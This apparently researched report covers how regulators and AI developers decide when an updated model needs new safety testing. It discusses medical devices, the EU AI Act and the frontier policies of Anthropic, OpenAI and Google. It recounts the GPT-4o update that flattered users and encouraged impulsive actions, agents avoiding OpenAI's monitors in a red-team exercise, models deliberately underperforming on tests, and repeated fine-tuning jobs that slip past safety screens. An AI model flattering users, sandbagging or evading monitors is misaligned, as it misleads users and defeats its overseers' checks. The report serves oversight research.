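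That controls the risk for one update. For a series of updates, a shared error budget limits the sum of the risks. If the hate-speech provider wants at most a 5 percent chance of approving any unacceptable patch in a year, it can allow each of the twelve monthly tests about a 0.42 percent chance of error. This limit holds even if the patches aren't independent. The stricter tests need about twice as many posts to keep the same 80 percent chance of approving a good patch.

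If a fixed allowance for bad approvals has to last indefinitely, each test uses up some of it, and the tests become stricter until almost nothing can pass. Feng and colleagues therefore restore the allowance used by each test after a fixed period. In their simulations, the expected number of bad approvals could not exceed 0.2 in any window of about 15 rounds, which still permits roughly two over 150 rounds. They suggest that experts could carry out a full review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

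The strict rule also delays good updates. In the last column of the table, the maker retrains an honest model on more and more data. Approving everything gave an average sensitivity of 92.2 percent, almost 10 points above the rule with the error budget. By the end, the two were less than a point apart, but in the meantime patients were worse off because they had to use an older model while evidence for a better one built up. If a regulator knew that a maker's updates were nearly always improvements, a strict rule would do more harm than good, but regulators usually don't know this.

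Both remedies rely on fresh test data. A maker that repeatedly tests on the same 300 patients can favour versions that happen to suit those patients, even without training on their data. IMVARIA reused the patients from its original study, which made the comparison more precise because both versions were tested on the same cases. Doing this once carries little risk, but after ten updates the results would be much harder to trust. Feng and colleagues' guarantees assume that makers test only on data collected after they propose the update.

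Fresh data can be slow to arrive. One of Feng and colleagues' examples is a blood test for cancer that is judged by whether a doctor diagnoses the disease within 30 months, so an update might have to wait that long for its results. Tight margins also require many patients. If two versions of Fibresolve were equally good and disagreed about as often as versions 1 and 2 did, it would take roughly 900 patients with IPF, or more than 3,000 patients in total at the study's mix of diagnoses, to have an 80 percent chance of showing that sensitivity had fallen by no more than 2 points.

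An update that performs well on fresh data may perform worse later if conditions change. In another simulation, the better of two versions changed over time, and the error-budget rule approved updates that looked good only temporarily. Average sensitivity under this rule was 68.7 percent, compared with 71.2 percent for a device that never changed. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that the earlier guarantees hold only if the data distribution stays the same, and looks for approval rules that can handle shifts. The hate-speech provider needs such a rule because its users' slang keeps changing.

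### Rules for AI outside medicine

The European Union's AI Act contains the nearest equivalent to a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). Before a provider sells a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, the system must go through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". For systems that continue to learn after release, it exempts changes to the system and its performance that the provider determined at the time of the first assessment and described in the technical documentation.

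Annex IV of the Act requires that documentation to include a detailed description of the planned changes and the technical measures that will keep the system compliant. This largely matches a PCCP's description and protocol, but the Act doesn't specify margins, sample sizes or what to compare an update with. For most high-risk uses listed in the Act, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so no outside body approves the range of changes. The article was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

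General-purpose models, including large language models, come under separate rules. Developers of the most powerful ones can show that they comply by following the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. A developer that signs the code's safety chapter submits a Model Report to the EU's AI Office, explaining why the model's risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that explanation. These conditions define a range of updates in words, although the developer chooses them.

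If the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that a change has materially undermined the explanation, it must update the report. The code's examples of such changes include further training, new tools and more computing power at the time of use. If the developer makes the change deliberately, it must finish the new risk assessment and update the report before releasing the changed model in the EU.

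The code also lets developers skip some of the usual evaluation work for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the new model must raise no materially different risk scenarios, score no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks of dangerous ability, apart from negligible differences, and have no known features that would increase the risk. The reference model must normally have gone through the full assessment, which limits bio-creep by preventing a model that took the shortcut from becoming the standard for the next one.

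The benchmarks are the weaker part of this shortcut because a test of biological knowledge could give the same score before and after an update that removed a model's refusals. The code's condition about known features would cover that loss only if the developer had noticed it. A developer could easily miss it, because in the fine-tuning experiments described earlier, harmless training data often weakened refusals while performance on the intended task improved.

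Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies another company's general-purpose model usually takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than one third of the computing used to train the original. This threshold is easy to check but is a poor measure of safety, because attackers in the experiments above removed safeguards with a tiny fraction of that amount.

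California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law doesn't define how large a modification has to be, but large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, largely follows California's approach and is due to take effect in January 2027.

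Neither state approves a model or its updates in advance. A developer that set a high threshold for "substantial" could release many small updates without a new report, and SB 53 has no rule for adding them up. Developers could avoid this by comparing each update with the last version they reported on, but the law doesn't require it.

### Where the medical comparison breaks down

FDA has not yet settled how to apply its methods to generative AI. In September 2026, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used the technology in a regulated way. In August, the agency had published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which it describes as a request for views, not as guidance or policy. The paper had drawn more than 500 comments with conflicting advice by the time the consultation closed, according to *GenAI*, an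 article from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals.

The FDA's discussion paper suggests testing a device against benchmarks of clinical knowledge, reasoning and safety, then checking it in clinical settings. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* explains that the maker would run the same benchmarks again after a modification, and that a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) is one way to arrange this. But Lenz (2026) objects in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA paper never explains how makers should set pass marks for a device whose outputs vary. She thinks that question should come before the discussion of risk and testing methods.

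Pass marks are easier to set for a narrow device such as Fibresolve, which gives one of two answers. Researchers could compare each answer with a diagnosis, which tissue samples supported in 94.7 percent of cases. Establishing the correct diagnosis still took effort, because experts reading such scans agree only moderately. A general-purpose chatbot writes free text about almost anything, and for many of its answers, no later event shows whether they were good.

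A developer could break general safety into many narrow measures, such as refusals in each language, accuracy on medical questions and resistance to flattery. Requiring an update to pass all of them doesn't increase the chance of approving a bad one, but it makes good ones very hard to approve. Suppose an update as good as the model it replaces has an 80 percent chance of passing each test. With 20 independent tests, it has about a 1 percent chance of passing them all. Raising that to 80 percent would take about two and a half times as many examples in each test. Even then, an update could still do harm that none of the 20 tests measures. For example, a model trained on insecure code began to give disturbing answers about unrelated subjects.

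A medical device also has an intended use, so its maker can design the tests around the patients and hospitals involved. People search for prompts that get round a chatbot's safeguards, whereas patients don't normally alter their own scans to fool the software. A 10-point margin may be tolerable for a device that only advises a doctor, but it is useless for harms that should happen less than once in a million requests.

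The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the agency has suggested this trade before but in her experience has been reluctant to make it. The trade suits errors that people can notice and correct. If June's hate-speech patch starts to flag harmless posts, the provider can go back to May's version within hours. Monitoring helps much less with a rare catastrophe, because the first observed failure may be the one the test was supposed to prevent.

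The comparison works better for narrow products built on general models. The hate-speech classifier has two possible answers, a labelled sample and a mostly stable purpose, so its provider could write a plan much like Fibresolve's. The provider would still have to handle updates to any language model it gets from another company.

Covington reports that FDA would hold the device maker responsible for evaluating the finished product, and that the agency has asked how makers could detect and respond to such updates, for instance through contracts or technical controls. The provider could require its supplier to keep a fixed version available for the whole year. If the supplier refused, the provider's plan would have to treat each new version as a modification and require testing before the switch.

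## How AI developers re-check a model after an update

Developers of language models have to decide how much testing each new version needs. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each include rules for this in their published policies on severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. None of these policies includes a proof about future updates, but a developer that releases a new version based on an older version's tests informally claims that the old evidence covers a range of models.

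### Anthropic's move from numbers to judgement

Anthropic's older rules set numerical limits on that range. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required a comprehensive assessment of any model "notably more capable" than the last one to have had such an assessment. That meant either a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements. Effective compute expresses progress as the extra training computation that would have produced it, so better algorithms count as well as more computation. A model below both limits needed no further testing, though the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, could order it.

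Anthropic measured both limits from the last full assessment, regardless of what it had released since. Three updates that each raised effective compute by a factor of 1.6 would together raise it by a factor of about 4.1 and trigger a new assessment. This kept small updates from adding up unnoticed, which can happen when a developer compares each version only with the previous one.

The six-month limit was cruder. Anthropic used calendar time because it could not measure how much fine-tuning and better prompting add to a model's abilities. The interval was originally three months. In its record of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) says that it finished one round of tests in 2024 three days late, and that it lengthened the interval to avoid rushed work.

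The first version of the policy also called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute between a tested model and the level considered dangerous. Because a new test was due after every fourfold increase, the buffer was meant to cover every model trained between tests. If it was right, those models would all stay at least a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level. Anthropic dropped the number in October 2024 because its methods couldn't predict such a buffer with confidence, and in one area its tests had never been designed to establish it. Version 2.2 called instead for informal forecasts of how much further training would improve the results before the next round of tests. It also left headroom for people who might modify the model in the following months, either through Anthropic's fine-tuning products or after stealing it, though Anthropic conceded that these effects were very hard to estimate.

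Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all its public models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those it has already reported on. A public model released between reports needs its own analysis only if Anthropic determines that it is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already publicly analysed. For an internal model, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The policy has no compute threshold that triggers a new analysis.

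Anthropic may analyse similar models together in one report if it justifies the grouping, and readers can examine that justification. They have less to examine for models released after the report. Its conclusions also apply to those models as long as Anthropic doesn't consider them "significantly" more capable, a word the policy doesn't define. Anthropic intends the reports to stay applicable for several months. It also promises to keep its safeguards as a report describes them or to disclose changes, generally in the next report, which may be up to six months away.

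The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The company must get an outside review only if the trust that helps oversee it asks for one, or if a report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need.

### What OpenAI and Google let a new version inherit

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds called High and Critical for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks an existing safeguards report doesn't address. It covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, but it covers an incremental update or a distilled model (one trained on a larger model's outputs) only if the model's capability has risen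 unexpectedly and significantly.

In a footnote to its framework, OpenAI presumes that models it distils, fine-tunes or compresses from a model below High "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless there is reason to believe that capability has risen significantly. The framework requires automated capability tests for every covered model, but an update that nobody expects to be more capable may not be covered, so an unexpected gain could go unnoticed.

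The presumption also matters less than it did in 2025, because OpenAI treats its GPT-5.6 models as High, and a model derived from one of them can't rely on it. Such a model can still inherit safeguards. In its framework, OpenAI anticipates that most deployments may need few new safeguards and little extra stress-testing, because it can reuse what it built for earlier ones. An internal Safety Advisory Group settles unclear cases and recommends whether to deploy, and the company's leadership decides.

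In May 2026 OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it meets its legal duties. OpenAI (2026) says the older framework is still the foundation of its approach. Under the new one, OpenAI "may" run "lighter-touch" evaluations at certain points, such as the release of an updated model, to determine whether a fuller response is needed, but it doesn't commit to running them.

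Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update its formal risk report on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is due in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's code of practice. The first exemption alone would cover a model that had become easier to talk into harmful answers but no more capable. A separate rule requires an update when OpenAI has reasonable grounds to think that its case for accepting the risk has been undermined, but that rule helps only after someone has noticed the problem.

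Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) counts versions as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. Google does a full "critical capability assessment" before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company, except in some low-risk trials. A later version needs another assessment only if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and Google also believes that this could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. These rules come from version 3.1, published in April, which was still the newest edition in late September according to Rijo (2026) in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*.

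Google runs a smaller check after each round of post-training (the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow the foundational run) to decide whether the model has changed enough to need another full assessment. The company looks at the model's origin, size and general benchmark scores, and may add short automated tests for dangerous abilities. It compares the new version with the last one that was fully assessed, so small gains over several updates can add up and trigger a full assessment, as they could under Anthropic's old rule.

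Google also sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical levels, to allow for model progress before the next full assessment. They serve the same purpose as Anthropic's abandoned buffer, but the framework gives no figure for the gap between the two levels. If models improve faster than expected, Google may move the alert thresholds or test more often.

Recent releases show why the definition of a "material" change matters. According to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), Neon was Google's fourth model in seven weeks and scored 61 on the firm's general index, one point above Gemini 4 Carbon. If Google counts the two as versions of one model, a one-point gain might not require a new assessment, and Carbon's assessment would then cover Neon. But on a visual reasoning test the firm uses, Neon scored 33.4 percent and Carbon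 28.4 percent at the same effort setting. A small change in an average can hide a larger change in a particular ability, and the average may not include the ability that matters for a dangerous use.

The three sets of rules compare as follows:

| Developer | What a new version can inherit | What triggers new work | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Published risk analysis of earlier models | Significantly greater capability, or significantly greater risk for internal models; a new report every 3 to 6 months in any case | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
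| OpenAI | A parent model's rating below High; existing safeguards | A plausible chance of reaching a threshold not yet addressed, including through an unexpected capability gain or a major change in how people can use the model | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group |
| Google | Full assessment of an earlier version | A material capability gain that could undermine the case for accepting the risk | Internal governance bodies |

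*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April edition, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited accountability to outsiders. The same is largely true of the other two, since in each case the company that wants to release the update also decides whether it is big enough to need testing.

### Why capability triggers miss changes in behaviour

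These triggers mostly depend on what a model can do, which is reasonable for a weak model. Google considers a model acceptable if it is below all of the company's thresholds, because such a model shouldn't have the abilities needed to contribute substantially to serious harm. A model that can't help anyone build a weapon still can't after an update removes its refusals.

The argument fails once a model passes a threshold, because its safety then depends on safeguards, which an update can weaken without making the model more capable. Even training on harmless code weakened refusals in Seth and colleagues' experiments.

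Capability tests aren't meant to detect such a loss. OpenAI wants to know what a determined attacker could get out of the model, so it runs these tests on a version that almost never refuses, which may have to be specially trained. That version could score the same whether or not an update had removed the public model's refusals, so only a new test of the public model's safeguards would reveal the loss.

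Anthropic's rule for internal models is better in this respect because it refers to risk, which can rise when a model's tendencies change. Google also considers tendencies, but mainly once a model has reached a threshold for stealth or for automating research. Developers still often use capability to decide which models to examine more closely. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was becoming difficult to rule out that a model had reached one of its thresholds for automated research, and that the necessary judgements were more subjective than it would like. It had therefore committed to reporting on the risk of sabotage for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded the capabilities of Claude Opus 4.5. That commitment wouldn't require a report for a model with the same capabilities but worse tendencies.

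### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Ten days after publishing its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made ChatGPT's default model flatter users. The company explained what happened in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (April 2025) and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025).

The update combined several changes intended to make better use of users' feedback, the model's memory of past conversations and more recent data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Reinforcement learning pushes a model towards answers that score well on all its reward signals together. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes, which had each looked beneficial individually, had collectively weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping flattery in check.

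A developer who tests two changes separately can miss a problem that appears only when they are combined. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 1 point and a flattering one 0.6, and two new signals each add 0.25 to the honest answer and 0.5 to the flattering one. With either new signal alone, the honest answer still scores higher, 1.25 to 1.1. With both, the flattering one does, 1.6 to 1.5.

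The combined update passed its tests. OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in a comparison with the old one seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but the release process included no test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable test results, released the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

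The user trial was weaker evidence than it appeared. Part of the update had trained the model to win users' approval, so approval was likely to rise whether or not the answers had improved. Testing the update required a measure that training hadn't already pushed up.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Besides flattering people, the new model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. To reduce the damage, the company that night changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

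Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process. It would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality as grounds for blocking a release even if the metrics looked good, and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned an early trial for users who wanted to give feedback, and promised to announce even subtle updates.

The new framework would not have required any of this. In April 2025 OpenAI judged all its models to be below the level of severe risk in the areas it tracked, and GPT-4o's increased flattery did not make it better at biology or hacking. The framework also no longer tracked persuasion, which was left to other company policies.

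A sycophancy test should detect sycophancy if it returns, but it wouldn't detect another unwanted trait that nobody has written a test for. In April 2025 there was no test for sycophancy, even though people inside the company had been discussing it.

### What system cards record

When developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card describing the safety tests they ran. Cards for minor updates show which tests the developers repeated and which conclusions they carried over.

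In its August 2025 addendum for Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic applied the old numerical rule. The model was an incremental update to Opus 4 and reached neither the fourfold nor the six-month limit, so the policy didn't require a comprehensive assessment. Anthropic voluntarily ran a shorter set of tests and kept the model under the same safeguards as Opus 4. Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to about 99 percent of requests that broke Anthropic's rules, up from about 97 percent for Opus 4.

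In November 2025 OpenAI published an addendum for GPT-5.1. It continued to treat the model as High in biology and chemistry and described the safeguards as largely the same as GPT-5's. OpenAI repeated its standard tests for forbidden content and released the version that reasons at length even though it did slightly worse than its predecessor in some categories. The addendum also included tests for emotional reliance and for conversations with people who show signs of a mental health crisis, which the checks on the GPT-4o update had not covered.

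By autumn 2026 a full assessment covered much more. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, has separate chapters on biological and other weapons, cybersecurity, manipulation and loss of control. It also assesses how well the safeguards resist attempts to bypass them, and whether the model recognises tests and deliberately underperforms. An alignment assessment covers cheating and overreach, among other things.

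Much of that concerns behaviour, whereas Google's rule for later versions is based on gains in capability. A version of Argon that was no more capable could therefore be released without a new full assessment, and the findings on cheating and resistance to misuse would then apply to it only by inference. Google could still repeat those tests, and they would be the most useful ones to repeat, because further post-training is the part of the process most likely to change their results.

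### Monitoring between releases

A developer can also monitor a model while it is changing. OpenAI stated in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) that it monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. This was a recent improvement. Researchers from the evaluation group METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used in July to monitor its internal AI agents. METR reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) that reinforcement learning runs were not monitored when the testing began, and that an agent could avoid the monitors in several ways.

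This kind of monitoring can reveal that a model is learning to cheat on its training tasks, but it is less informative about how the finished model will behave outside those tasks. In the experiments on insecure code, monitoring only the training examples would have revealed flawed programs but no sign of the emergent misalignment that followed.

For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic plans to keep logs of all its critical development work and have AI systems search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour by people or models, and training data or methods that conflict with its published document on how its models should behave. These searches could find the cause of a bad update before anyone has noticed the effect.

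For some risks, developers expect to rely mainly on monitoring after release. OpenAI, for example, thinks monitoring may address harmful manipulation, including influence campaigns, better than tests before deployment. Monitoring allowed OpenAI to notice the fault in GPT-4o within days and reverse it, but all users had the model in the meantime.

Products that learn from live use leave even less time for checks. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (September 2025) describes how the company behind the coding tool Cursor updates the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. The company releases a new version, records which suggestions programmers accept, trains on the results and releases again. Each cycle takes one and a half to two hours. At that speed a company could release a thousand versions in three months, the shortest interval between Anthropic's Risk Reports. Automated tests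 can keep up, but expert reviewers can't examine each version. The practical choices are to restrict what such a model is allowed to do, as Cursor's narrow task already does, or to limit how far it may drift from a version that people have examined properly.

### Checks on customers' fine-tuned models

A developer that lets customers fine-tune its model no longer chooses the training data. OpenAI lists introducing fine-tuning among the changes that can make existing reports on a model inapplicable, even though the model itself is the same. Anthropic warned in its 2025 policy that fine-tuning can easily remove safeguards, and that a model might be unable to pass the company's tests for resistance to misuse if untrusted users could fine-tune it without moderation.

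The developer can still check each customer's fine-tuned model, because the model runs on the developer's computers. According to its 2025 fine-tuning documentation, OpenAI screened the customer's examples before training, then tested the finished model in several categories, such as hate, self-harm and violence. It blocked the model if too many answers in any category failed.

Testing each fine-tuned model separately avoids the need for a claim about a range of updates. But the tests can miss harm that their categories don't cover. General categories would have missed most of the harm in Seth and colleagues' experiment with loan decisions, and a test in English could miss a loss of safety in Korean or Portuguese.

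Customers can also try more than once. Suppose a service asks 100 questions in a category and blocks any model that fails more than five. A model with a true failure rate of 8 percent would still have about an 18 percent chance of passing. If a customer submitted ten slightly different jobs that each produced such a model, and the results were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be about 86 percent. With 1,000 questions and the same 5 percent limit, such a model would almost never pass. The service could also count a customer's failed jobs and apply a stricter limit to the next job.
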